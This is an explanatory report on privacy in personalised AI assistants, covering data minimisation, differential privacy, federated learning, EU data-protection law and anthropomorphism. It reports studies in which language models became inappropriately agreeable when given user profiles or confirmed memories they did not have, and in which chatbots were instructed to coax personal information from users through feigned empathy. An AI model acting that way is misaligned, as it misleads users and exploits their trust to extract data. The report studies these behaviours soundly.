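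Counting complaints wouldn't show how common the harm is, because the people affected often can't tell that anything has happened. The traveller at 30° sees a higher fare for the express but can't know that the seller worked out they would pay it.

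## Limiting what is collected, inferred and kept

The ticket seller could raise the fare unnoticed because the assistant knew θ more precisely than the booking required. Designers can have the assistant learn less about the traveller, keep what it learns for a shorter time and send less of it elsewhere. Each measure prevents only some leaks, and some protect the traveller from outsiders but not from the company that runs the assistant.

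### Asking only what could change the decision

*Data minimisation* means collecting and keeping no more personal data than a purpose requires. In preference learning, a question meets this standard if its answer could change what the assistant does. When choosing between the original train and the night bus, the assistant can stop asking questions once it knows which side of 45° the traveller is on.

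Stopping there would also have made the price rise harder to hide. At the higher fare, the bus is the better trip for anyone whose θ is above 36.9°. An assistant that knows θ is 30° books the train anyway, but one that knows only that θ is between 14.0° and 45° can't be sure the train is still better, so it has a reason to show the traveller the new fare. The traveller then has to answer another question, which is a drawback.

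The same test applies to records. *From Volume to Value* (2026) describes a memory system for phones that keeps only the data relevant to a user's preferences, partly because a phone can't store everything. But no matter how little an assistant keeps, the seller can still infer from a train booking that θ is probably below 45°.

### Barring unrelated inferences

Collecting less doesn't control what a model infers from the information it still receives. Someone who needs a bus that arrives before an early hospital shift may have to mention the shift, which hints at their job. To limit what the assistant takes from that message, a designer could allow the language model that reads it only three outputs, "prefers the faster trip", "prefers the cheaper trip" and "no evidence", and have ordinary software reject anything else. This is more dependable than telling the model to ignore the traveller's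 job, because the software can check what the model outputs but not what it has inferred. However, whoever runs the model can still read the message.

Three outputs are too few for a general assistant, so its designers need another way to decide which inferences are inappropriate. *Contextual integrity*, a theory developed by Helen Nissenbaum, holds that a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of its context. *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory's five parameters to describe any flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the *transmission principle*, meaning the terms on which the information passes from sender to recipient.

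A patient who tells a doctor about an illness doesn't expect the doctor to tell an employer. Similarly, a traveller who reveals θ to an assistant expects the assistant to use it to book trips. Passing θ to a ticket seller changes who receives it, and using it within the company to decide which adverts to show changes the terms on which it was shared. A designer therefore needs to consider who receives θ and how it is used, even if θ is a fairly harmless number.

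The theory depends on shared norms, and people have had little time to form any about AI assistants. Zhang and colleagues propose that an assistant learn each user's privacy preferences, much as it learns other preferences. For instance, it could ask whether to use an old conversation for this session only or add it to a permanent profile, and learn from the user's choice. It could also learn from the permissions the user has given other apps and, in more advanced systems, from physiological signals. Their position paper doesn't test the idea. A record of what someone wants to hide is also itself a sensitive user model, and collecting bodily signals to build it would be more intrusive than collecting most of the data it protects. A few fixed rules seem better for a travel assistant.

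### Which inferences people accept

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to judge inferences from their own conversations. The researchers' software read each person's exported chats, extracted facts and then inferred things the person hadn't stated. A request for help with a sick note, for example, may reveal something about the writer's health and relationship with their manager. Participants picked six inferences that stood out to them, and the software added the ones it ranked as most sensitive among the rest. Participants rated 215 inferences in total.

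Participants were mostly more curious than distressed, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. However, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, averaging 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those that were intrusive but unsurprising. People seem to object partly to what a system infers and partly to not having realised that it could.

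Participants considered 166 of the inferences accurate, but thought 23 of these were not useful for the system to know. One person used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Another 22 inferences were wrong and made participants uncomfortable. For example, one participant had pasted a job description into a chat, and the software treated a detail from it as a fact about the participant.

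Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. The table shows average ratings from 1 to 5.

| Who would use it, and for what | All inferences | Relationships | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to target adverts | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

Contextual integrity predicts these differences, but each question combined a recipient with a purpose, so the study can't separate their effects. About half of the participants also found the idea of other companies' tools too abstract to distinguish from advertisers. The sample was small, fairly young and familiar with AI, and people who dislike being profiled may be less willing to upload their chats to a study. I trust the gap between the platform and other recipients more than the platform's high average.

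Participants wanted to correct false inferences, restrict who could use true but private ones, and have temporary ones expire. Several wanted the system to ask before sharing anything with another company. Monteiro and colleagues suggest letting people accept or reject each inference when the system makes it, and showing the supporting messages beside it. They admit that approving every use could become an unreasonable burden.

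They also argue that such controls can improve both privacy and usefulness, since many of the inferences that bothered participants were wrong or irrelevant. But participants also rated 15 inferences as both accurate and uncomfortable, and a system that drops one of these may lose information that would have improved its answers.

### Keeping the region for one session

If the assistant deletes the region after each booking, a thief who breaks in next month won't find it. The traveller then has to answer questions again each time, as with USERALIGN's fresh starts, but that hardly matters to someone who travels four times a year.

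Deleting data doesn't remove copies already held elsewhere, such as in the provider's logs or the seller's record of the booking. It also makes some mistakes harder to find. An assistant that has deleted its record of last month's work trips can't notice that they conflict with this month's holiday, although it is also less likely to apply what it learned from those trips to the holiday.

### Storing it on the person's device

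Any phone can store two angles and do the arithmetic to update them, but language models need much more memory and power. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) used an iPhone 17 Pro to train personal *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that adjust a fixed model to one user. These adapters improved results on a personalisation benchmark as much as adapters trained on a server did, so keeping the data on the phone did not measurably reduce accuracy.

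Training on the phone with a history of 405 product reviews used about half a battery charge, and a history of 987 reviews drained a full charge before training finished. Shorter histories of film tags, typically 36 records, took about 3 minutes. The app had to stay open with the screen on. The phone also had to start from a model that a server had already trained for the task on data from many other users.

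An adapter works only with one version of the underlying model. *Heirloom* (2026) reports that Apple's on-device model changed at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026. Retraining the adapter each time would require the original examples, which is a reason to keep data that the phone could otherwise delete. *Heirloom* proposes training the new adapter to imitate the old personal model instead. A region of possible values avoids the problem, because 14.0° and 56.3° mean the same thing whichever model the phone runs.

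On-device storage protects the traveller from the provider only if the app sends nothing back. If the app includes θ in a request to a language model on a server, the provider receives it. Someone who knows the phone's passcode can also read θ on the phone, and the ticket seller can still see the bookings.

### Letting the person see and correct it

The assistant could show the traveller what it has inferred by giving an example, such as "I'd usually book you the express over the slow train". This would be clearer than "θ is between 14.0° and 56.3°", because few people would know whether to object to that. If the example is wrong, the traveller can say so, and the assistant can discard the choice that led to it.

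*YazSes* (2026), an offline dictation system, has a learning feature that is off by default and stores encrypted transcripts on the user's device. When the user runs the feature, it proposes changes, such as new vocabulary, and the user decides whether to accept them. It tests each proposal on later recordings that weren't used to make it, and flags the proposals that fail. Its developers haven't yet measured how much the feature improves dictation.

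People can judge an inference better if they can see the evidence for it, but keeping that evidence conflicts with data minimisation. An assistant can avoid most of this conflict by asking the user about an inference straight away, showing the message it came from, and then deleting the message once it has recorded the user's verdict. The user may still approve a false inference, and anyone who borrows the phone can read the profile. Correcting an inference changes only the copy that the assistant controls.

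### Adding noise before anything leaves the device

LoRe and CAPE needed only a few answers from each new person because they had learned from many others, so providers have a good reason to want some data from users. *Differential privacy* limits how much such a system can reveal about any one person whose data it learned from.

*Randomized response*, which Stanley Warner introduced for surveys in 1965, is the simplest way to achieve it. Suppose the provider wants to know whether the traveller chose the express or the slow train. The phone tosses a virtual coin and reports the true choice if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the phone tosses again and reports "express" for heads and "slow train" for tails. The report is therefore true with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

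A traveller who chose the express produces the report "express" 75% of the time, and one who chose the slow train produces it 25% of the time. A report can therefore raise the odds that the traveller chose the express by a factor of at most 3. After an "express" report, a provider that had put the chance at 50% would now put it at 75%, and one that had put it at 10% would now put it at 25%.

The general definition compares two possible inputs that differ only in the data to be protected. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every possible output,

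P(output given one input) ≤ e^ε × P(output given the other input)

Smaller values of ε mean more privacy. In this example e^ε is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.10. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the formula for any ε when there are two possible answers:

chance of a true report = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

Suppose the phone sends noisy versions of the traveller's first two choices, and the reports happen to be "express" and "minibus". If the provider starts by treating all angles on the circle as equally likely, it reasons as follows.

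| Angles | Share of the circle | Chance of these two reports | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit both reports (14.0° to 56.3°) | 11.7% | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 | 30% |
| Fit one report | 76.5% | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 | 66% |
| Fit neither report | 11.7% | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | 3% |

The provider multiplies each share by the chance beside it and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Exact answers would put all the probability in the range from 14.0° to 56.3°, while noisy ones raise that range's probability from 11.7% to only about 30%. But noise can't hide what the provider could reasonably assume already. If it assumes nobody wants slow or expensive trips for their own sake, it starts with 47% in that range and ends with about 73%.

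The noise affects estimates about large groups much less. If 60% of 1,000 travellers prefer the express, about 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55% of the reports will show that preference. The provider knows how often phones change answers, so it can work back from 55% to 60%. Its estimate has a typical error of about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for exact answers, so it needs roughly four times as many people for the same precision. The traveller's own assistant need not lose any accuracy, because it can use the exact answers on the phone.

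### Privacy for one answer or for a person

The values of ε add up across reports. Two reports at 1.10 each make 2.20, so together they can multiply the odds between two possible pairs of answers by 9. If the phone answers the same question nine times with fresh noise, there is a 95% chance that most of its reports are correct. The phone can prevent this by storing its first noisy report and repeating it.

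Answers to different questions have to share a budget. To keep the total for both travel answers at 1.10, the phone can allow each only 0.55, which lowers the chance of a true report to 63%. The range would then end with about 20% of the probability instead of 30%. If ten answers shared the budget, each report would be true only 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

A claim of "ε = 1" can therefore mean very different things, depending on how much of a person's data it covers. *Optimal Differentially Private Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) distinguishes protecting a single comparison from protecting all the comparisons one person supplies. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) likewise treats protecting a whole preference profile as the stronger guarantee. That guarantee is harder to provide, and *Towards User-level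 Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) finds that randomized response loses much of its usefulness when each person gives many answers. For a personal assistant, protecting the whole person usually matters more, because a year of answers could reveal a lot even if one choice of train is not sensitive.

### How much accuracy privacy costs

Noise protects people from the provider only if their own devices add it, as in the *local* model of differential privacy. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) notes that the guarantee then survives any later processing, as long as nobody goes back to the raw answers. In the *central* model, as *SquareχPO* (2025) describes it, the provider has the raw data and adds noise during training. This protects contributors from people who see the trained model, but contributors have to trust the provider.

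In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared methods of both kinds on 161,000 conversations in which people had chosen the better of two responses. Reversing someone's choice changes a training step along only one direction, which depends on the text of the responses. Their method, PrivDPO, adds noise only in that direction, arranged so that the errors cancel out on average. The table shows how often one model, Qwen2.5-3B, ranked new pairs of responses as people had. Guessing would score 50%.

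| Method | Whom it protects the answers from | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrivDPO | People who see the trained model | 59.4% | 63.6% |
| Randomized response | The provider too, if devices add the noise | 58.6% | 60.3% |

Ordinary training scored 64.8%, about one percentage point higher than PrivDPO at ε = 1. Adding protection from the provider lowered the score by another 3.3 points on this model, and by 1.0 and 2.2 on the two others. Most results come from a single run, and repeated runs varied by about a point, so the smallest of these gaps may be due to chance. The older approach of adding noise to the whole training step scored only 55% even at ε = 16, but it also protects the text of the conversations, which the methods in the table don't. The guarantees in the table cover only one answer at a time.

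Survey answers can be far more personal than ratings of chatbot responses. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, used the World Values Survey, which asks about religion, politics and gender. They trained a model to predict a group's typical answer to each question, and report that randomized response at ε = 16 did as well as training without privacy protection. With four possible answers, this setting changes only about one label in three million, so a loss of accuracy would be surprising. The privacy guarantee also covers only one label, but each answer appears with about 20 rewordings of its question.

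Their test on a set of opinion polls is more useful. On a scale where 1 means a model's answers match the population's exactly, the untrained model scored 0.686 and ordinary training raised this to 0.843. Randomized response reached 0.836 at ε = 5, where about 98% of labels stay true if there are four options. At the stronger setting of ε = 1, where fewer than half stay true, it reached 0.748, losing about 60% of the improvement from ordinary training. The researchers had the raw answers throughout, so even the stronger setting protects people only from those who later examine the model.

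A provider can also use the private data to generate artificial comparisons and train on those. The method in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise aims to stop outsiders, rather than the provider, from inferring people's data from the tuned model's responses.

None of these methods prevents a model from inferring something new from a user's current message. Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about the people whose data trained it. But if the training data show that travellers who ask about early hospital shifts are often nurses, the model can still infer that a traveller who asks about them may be a nurse, even if the data include nothing from that traveller.

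### Learning across many devices

*Federated learning* trains a shared model without collecting everyone's raw data. A server sends the model to people's devices, each device improves its copy using local data, and the server averages the changes. The provider never receives the comparisons, but Geyko and colleagues cite work showing that it can be possible to reconstruct a user's history from the changes. Federated learning therefore doesn't fully protect users from the provider unless the devices also add noise or hide the individual changes from the server.

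Averaging also brings back the problem of a single θ for everybody. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) points out that two people may give opposite labels to the same pair of responses. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) describes an earlier system whose shared model got worse as its users' preferences diverged.

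*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) represents each user's preferences as a list of 32 numbers. In the paper's simulation, half of the users had data only about which responses were more helpful, and half only about which were less harmful. A language model judged each tuned system's responses against those of an untuned one. With 10 users, the personalised system won 73% of comparisons on helpfulness and 96% on harmlessness, while a shared model won 52% and 83%. With 100 users, each of whom had less data, the personalised system won 60% and 92%, and the shared model 41% and 75%.

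Personalisation clearly helped, but the results don't show what is lost by keeping the data on people's devices, because the study didn't compare this approach with a personalised system trained on pooled data. The privacy claim is also weaker than it sounds. Every participating device sends the server its user's average list of preferences, without added noise, and the server passes the lists on to other devices. As when the traveller's bookings stay on the phone but θ is uploaded, the provider receives the inferred preferences without the data behind them.

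In *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026), each device keeps its own reward model and returns only a score for each response the server submits. If the reward model is simple, a few scores are enough to reveal all of it. Suppose the server requests the travel assistant's scores for trips at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Subtracting the first score from each of the others gives numbers proportional to cos θ and sin θ. Their ratio is tan θ, so three queries reveal the exact angle, even if the device rescales its scores first. A neural network would take many more queries, but the user might not notice those either.

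### Inferred data under European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant wanted to see his marked exam script. The EU's Court of Justice held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, because the definition includes opinions and assessments. On this reading, a θ that an assistant infers and stores under the traveller's name is personal data, whether or not it is right.

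An earlier case, *YS and Others* (2014), partly points the other way. The Court held that the legal analysis in a file on a residence permit application was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. A provider might compare an assistant's intermediate reasoning to that analysis, but the comparison would be harder to defend for a stored score that the assistant uses to make decisions about one person.

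The GDPR makes data minimisation a legal duty. Companies may process only the personal data necessary for a stated purpose, and may not keep it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court of Justice of the EU held that this principle prevents a social network from targeting advertisements with all the personal data it has gathered, without limits on time or type of data. The same reasoning seems to count against an AI assistant that keeps ten years of a user's emails in order to book train tickets.

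The regulation gives stronger protection to data that reveal matters such as health, religion or political opinions, and prohibits processing them unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A Lithuanian case, *OT* (2022), concerned officials who had to publish their partners' names, which could reveal their sexual orientation. The Court held that the protection covers information that someone could deduce in this way. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it added that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. The weight a person gives to speed is unlikely to get this protection, but a record of weekly trips to a dialysis clinic probably would.

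People can ask a company for a copy of their data, have errors corrected and, in many cases, have the data deleted. Inferences are harder to correct. If an assistant has recorded that θ is probably 30° and the traveller's true angle is 60°, the record may still be an accurate account of the assistant's estimate. The right to take data to a competitor is narrower because it covers only data the person provided. European regulators' guidance excludes inferred data, so a traveller may be able to take their bookings to another assistant but not θ.

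Extra rules apply to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), it held that the person affected is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. Using someone's profile to book a train would rarely have serious enough effects, but using it to set their credit limit could.

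Adding noise to data doesn't necessarily take it outside the regulation. A report that is true 75% of the time is still personal data if the provider can link it to the traveller's account, but properly anonymous totals for a large group are not. The ticket seller who infers θ from bookings also has duties to a traveller it can identify, but the traveller can't easily enforce them without knowing about the inference.

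## When a system seems to understand its user

After a year of good bookings, the traveller may feel that the assistant understands them, although it stores only a range for θ. *Anthropomorphism* is attributing human traits, such as understanding or care, to a system. It matters for privacy because people tend to confide in someone who seems to understand them, and the assistant can use anything the traveller confides to infer more about them.

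A designer, or even the traveller, may also mistake the statistical profile for the person it summarises, and read "chose the cheaper trip twice" as "values thrift".

### Does personalisation lead to trust and disclosure?

Personalisation could create a feedback loop in which accurate recommendations make someone feel understood, so they trust the system and tell it more, which helps it make more accurate recommendations. Language models can infer a lot from what people write, but it takes experiments to find out whether personalisation makes people more trusting and open.

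Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested several steps of the loop at once in *Tailored to you*. They randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots, and 992 participants completed five daily 15–20 minute conversations about their relationships. The first chatbot kept nothing between sessions, the second received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third received a summary of a long survey the participant had filled in beforehand.

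Participants rated the chatbots with memory and survey data as more personal than the ordinary chatbot, by 0.67 and 0.79 standard deviations. But they did not feel closer to these chatbots or report disclosing more to them. Closeness grew by about 0.15 points per session with all three chatbots. In a test of over-reliance, participants accepted no more impossible suggestions from the personalised chatbots than from the ordinary one.

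Software counted the pieces of personal information in participants' messages. The count grew by 0.16 per session with the ordinary chatbot and by 0.25 with the one that had memory. The averages over the whole study were 3.04 and 3.34, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. Memory may therefore lead people to disclose slightly more without noticing, but Akbulut and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. Closeness and disclosure rose together, but the study can't show whether one caused the other.

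Participants with either personalised chatbot were less willing to follow its advice after the first session. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a system that seems to know them too soon. That can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbot with memory had nothing to remember on the first day. They also point out that it was already instructed to personalise, which may have changed its advice.

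Feeling understood may differ from feeling close. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, people whose chatbot had a memory of data from their wearable devices praised its tailored responses far more often. They also tended to feel more understood, but the difference in ratings wasn't significant.

The best evidence on trust comes from Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. They had 2,400 people in six countries talk to versions of a chatbot that were more or less human-like. The most human-like version had a name, an informal tone and uneven response times, and was instructed to be warm and ask friendly follow-up questions. The plainest had a robot emoji and a neutral, factual tone. Participants then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with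 real incentives.

Participants rated the most human-like version 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale, and they wrote more to it. But they entrusted almost exactly the same number of points to both versions, and the data ruled out an average difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations. Human-like design also didn't make the chatbot seem more competent, which may be why trust stayed the same. Brazilian participants reported more trust in human-like versions and Japanese participants reported less trust in one of them, but these differences are tentative because only about 100 people per country used each version. The conversations were short and about everyday topics such as food, so they provide little evidence about people who confide in a companion for months.

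Disclosure seems to depend more on what a chatbot asks. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, each combining one of three language models with one of four sets of instructions. One set left the chatbot as it was. The others had it ask openly for personal information, help the user before asking, or ask while offering empathy, stories about other people and promises of confidentiality.

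The chatbots instructed to ask for information all got more than the ordinary one, which rarely asked. The empathic chatbots got less than the two blunter kinds, although they asked about as often. But participants trusted the empathic chatbots as much as the ordinary one, considered them less of a privacy risk than the blunter ones, and seem to have lied to them less. Of 40 participants whom the researchers caught giving false details, 33 had talked to a blunter chatbot and only 4 to an empathic one. Zhan and colleagues call the empathic strategy the most effective, which is true only if effectiveness includes keeping people from noticing the risk. However, the researchers' software counted false details along with true ones, so the blunter chatbots' lead in usable information may be smaller than it appears.

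Studies conflict on whether people disclose more to a chatbot or robot that talks about itself. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) describes a three-week experiment by Lee and colleagues in which a chatbot that shared things about itself encouraged people to disclose more deeply. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), people working with a robot that didn't look human disclosed more when it shared less about itself. What the robot shared may have seemed inauthentic, or its talk of past conversations may have made people wonder what it would repeat about them.

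The strongest support for the loop comes from interviews. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), users of AI companions described opening up more over time, and some said they had shared more than they intended. Several blamed the AI's friendliness and attentiveness. One participant, by contrast, called ChatGPT "the very intelligent box that I put information into". People can be wrong about their own motives, so these accounts don't establish a cause. But a five-day study of strangers would be most likely to miss an effect in companion users.

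Experiments have shown that people notice personalisation and that human-like design increases anthropomorphism. They haven't shown that either increases trust in general, and the evidence that memory increases disclosure is weak. None of these studies followed the same people through every step, from personalisation to trust, disclosure and more accurate inferences, so the complete loop is still a conjecture.

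### When agreement passes for understanding

A system can seem to understand someone just by agreeing with them. *Sycophancy* is agreement when the user needed a correction or a second opinion. Several studies have tested whether a language model is more likely to be sycophantic when it is given information about its user.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular invented person. They gave the messages to 14 models, varying the accompanying material, and used a language model to grade the responses. Its grades matched human judgments about 92% of the time.

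| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the person | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with the person | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long conversation about science and maths | +2.42 |
| A long personal conversation without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Somebody else's profile | Little change |
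| A long conversation about science and maths | −1.45 |

The matching profile made every model more agreeable, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so the choice of model matters more than the profile. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test. It measures how easily a matching profile sways a model when someone is trying to influence it, and ordinary requests are usually less loaded.

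In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected real conversations from 38 American college students, who used a chatbot for two weeks and sent it an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. The table shows how often responses were sycophantic when the model had no information about the student, and the change in percentage points when it had some.

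| Model | No information | With the student's chats | With a memory profile drawn from the chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

A profile contains less information than the chats it summarises, yet it increased agreeableness much more in three models. This is probably because the profile came with an instruction to personalise the response and the chats didn't. Developers can easily change that instruction, and the results for GPT 5.1 suggest that a model can use a profile without becoming more agreeable.

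Jain and colleagues also had students rate explanations of political topics by Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini. The explanations moved closer to a student's own politics, by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, only when the model had inferred those politics accurately. A more accurate profile can therefore make a slanted explanation harder to recognise, because the explanation sounds right to the reader.

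Earlier disclosures can have a similar influence. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) varied how much a simulated user had disclosed earlier while keeping the latest message equally personal. The earlier disclosures affected whether models accepted or challenged the user's view of a situation, and most of the differences were still detectable after four turns of shallower conversation. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots with memory, includes cases where a model confirms a memory it doesn't have. If the traveller says "as I told you, I can't stand night buses" but never told the assistant that, an agreeable assistant might confirm it and leave out the bus.

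Part of this tendency may come from attempts to make AI more caring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with another model as judge. When the judge's instructions favoured values such as supportiveness and social harmony, the trained model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. One set of instructions rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers chose 20 values that they expected to encourage agreement, so typical instructions probably have a smaller effect.

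Human ratings seem to contribute less to AI systems' tendency to agree with users than researchers often assume. In three sets of human comparisons, people favored the more agreeable response by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. This preference was often strongest when the user was right.

### Taking the profile for the person

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 travellers value thrift in most parts of their lives and choose the cheaper of two trips 80% of the time. The other 800 choose it 40% of the time, perhaps because the train is full or money is short that month. An assistant labels everyone who makes two cheap choices in a row as "values thrift". If the choices are independent, the label goes to

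200 × 0.8² = 128 thrifty travellers

800 × 0.4² = 128 other travellers

The label is wrong for half of the people who get it, but it still helps predict bookings. Labelled travellers choose the cheaper trip on their next booking 60% of the time, compared with 48% for all travellers. A designer who checks only the predictions would see them improve and might conclude that the assistant had discovered what these people value.

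The error spreads when the assistant uses the label elsewhere. The label "values thrift" seems to justify picking a cheap hotel for someone's honeymoon, while the record "chose the cheaper trip twice" does not. Someone who reads the label later also can't tell that it is based on two bookings.

Language models make such labels easy to produce because they turn numbers into fluent descriptions. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro converted participants' survey answers into short portraits, so that a score of 4 out of 5 became "often stays on task". That phrase sounds as if it came from somebody who had watched the participant work. The rewording may help a chatbot use the answers, but it removes the score, which was the reader's best clue that the description came from a questionnaire.

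Showing people their own profiles catches some of these errors. In Jain and colleagues' study, 71% of students found GPT 4.1 Mini's description of their politics at least somewhat accurate, compared with 45% for Claude Sonnet 4's. In some of the remaining cases, the model had declined to guess, which is better than inventing an answer. But people sometimes defer to a confident description of themselves, as some of Yun and colleagues' participants did.

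### The case for human-like interfaces

Conversation is an easy way to use a computer. A traveller can describe a complicated journey in their own words, and the assistant can ask about whatever is missing. In another experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 1,100 people in ten countries talked to a chatbot, and 76% said they would like future AI to be more human-like.

When the researchers asked participants what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well it took account of their perspective, and 23% how fast it responded. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Most of the qualities they mentioned don't require a chatbot to pretend to have feelings. A travel assistant, for example, can keep track of a conversation and answer promptly without claiming to be excited about a user's holiday.

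Human-like interfaces might also encourage people to seek help with things they find embarrassing, such as debt or illness. *Before Bringing It Up* describes an experiment by Ho and colleagues in which disclosing emotions had comparable effects whether people believed they were talking to a chatbot or a person. Trained people conducted all the conversations, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot's replies would have worked as well. After five days in a study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking acquaintances, friends or experts.

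That comfort may have a drawback. Participants who used the ordinary chatbot or the one with memory became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those whose chatbot used survey data showed no such decline for friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that a chatbot using survey data feels more like a machine and so is less of a substitute for a friend. Neither their study nor Ho and colleagues' compared a human-like interface with a plain one, so the claim that human-likeness itself leads more people to seek help still needs testing.

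Conversation gets people to say more. In Zhan and colleagues' study, over 90% of people disclosed personal information to chatbots instructed to collect it, compared with 24% on a form that promised a more personal conversation in return. People also gave the chatbots fuller answers. This could help a clinic that needs a patient's history, but it would equally help a company that wants to build profiles for advertisers.

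### Wording, labels and other remedies

An assistant can describe its evidence instead of the person. If a travel assistant says "Your last two bookings were the cheaper option, so cheaper trips come first in this list", the traveller has something specific to check. "I know how careful you are with money" gives them nothing specific to check and wrongly implies that the assistant knows them personally. If the evidence is limited, the assistant can add "two bookings may not show what you usually prefer". Impersonal wording, such as "this list" instead of "I picked these for you", makes it clearer that the traveller is reading the output of a calculation.

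This exact wording needs its own test, but Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' plainest chatbot suggests what the drawbacks might be. People found it less human-like and wrote less to it, but trusted it just as much. That result may bother a company that profits from long conversations, but a traveller who wants a ticket has little reason to mind.

Designers can also stop a system from claiming feelings. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' ten-country study, the chatbot couldn't claim to have emotions or a body, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. Even so, 78% rated it as empathetic and 75% as conscious. The rating scales may have suggested these ideas, since almost nobody brought up consciousness unprompted, but banning such claims doesn't prevent anthropomorphism.

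The ban may still be worthwhile, and may hurt companies less than they fear. *CompanionSim* (2026), which tested reactions to simulated chatbots, links claims of a relationship with the user to lower likability and trust. Disclaimers about being an AI also lowered likability and one kind of trust, so people seem to dislike false intimacy but also dislike being reminded that it is false.

A label that identifies a chatbot as AI adds little when people already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), about 1,500 people saw an AI label, a disclosure that the chatbot intended to persuade them, or neither. Of those who saw neither, 98% knew they had talked to an AI chatbot. Disclosing the persuasive intent made the chatbot less persuasive. The equivalent for a travel assistant would be to tell travellers that the company earns more when they take the train.

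To reduce sycophancy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding or rewriting the profile when a task calls for correction or disagreement. The assistant needs θ to rank trips, but not to answer "was I wrong to book without asking my partner?" A designer can give θ only to the software that ranks trips and keep it out of the language model's prompt, which also helps with data minimisation. But long personal conversations made models somewhat more agreeable even without a profile, and withholding θ won't remove that effect.

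*Before Bringing It Up* distinguishes storing information from having permission to use it for a particular purpose. Someone who once told an AI companion about a bereavement hasn't agreed to hear about it every week. The companion could use some memories freely, ask before raising others and leave the rest alone until the user brings them up. Experiments are still needed to test whether these levels match what users expect.

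### China's rules on human-like services

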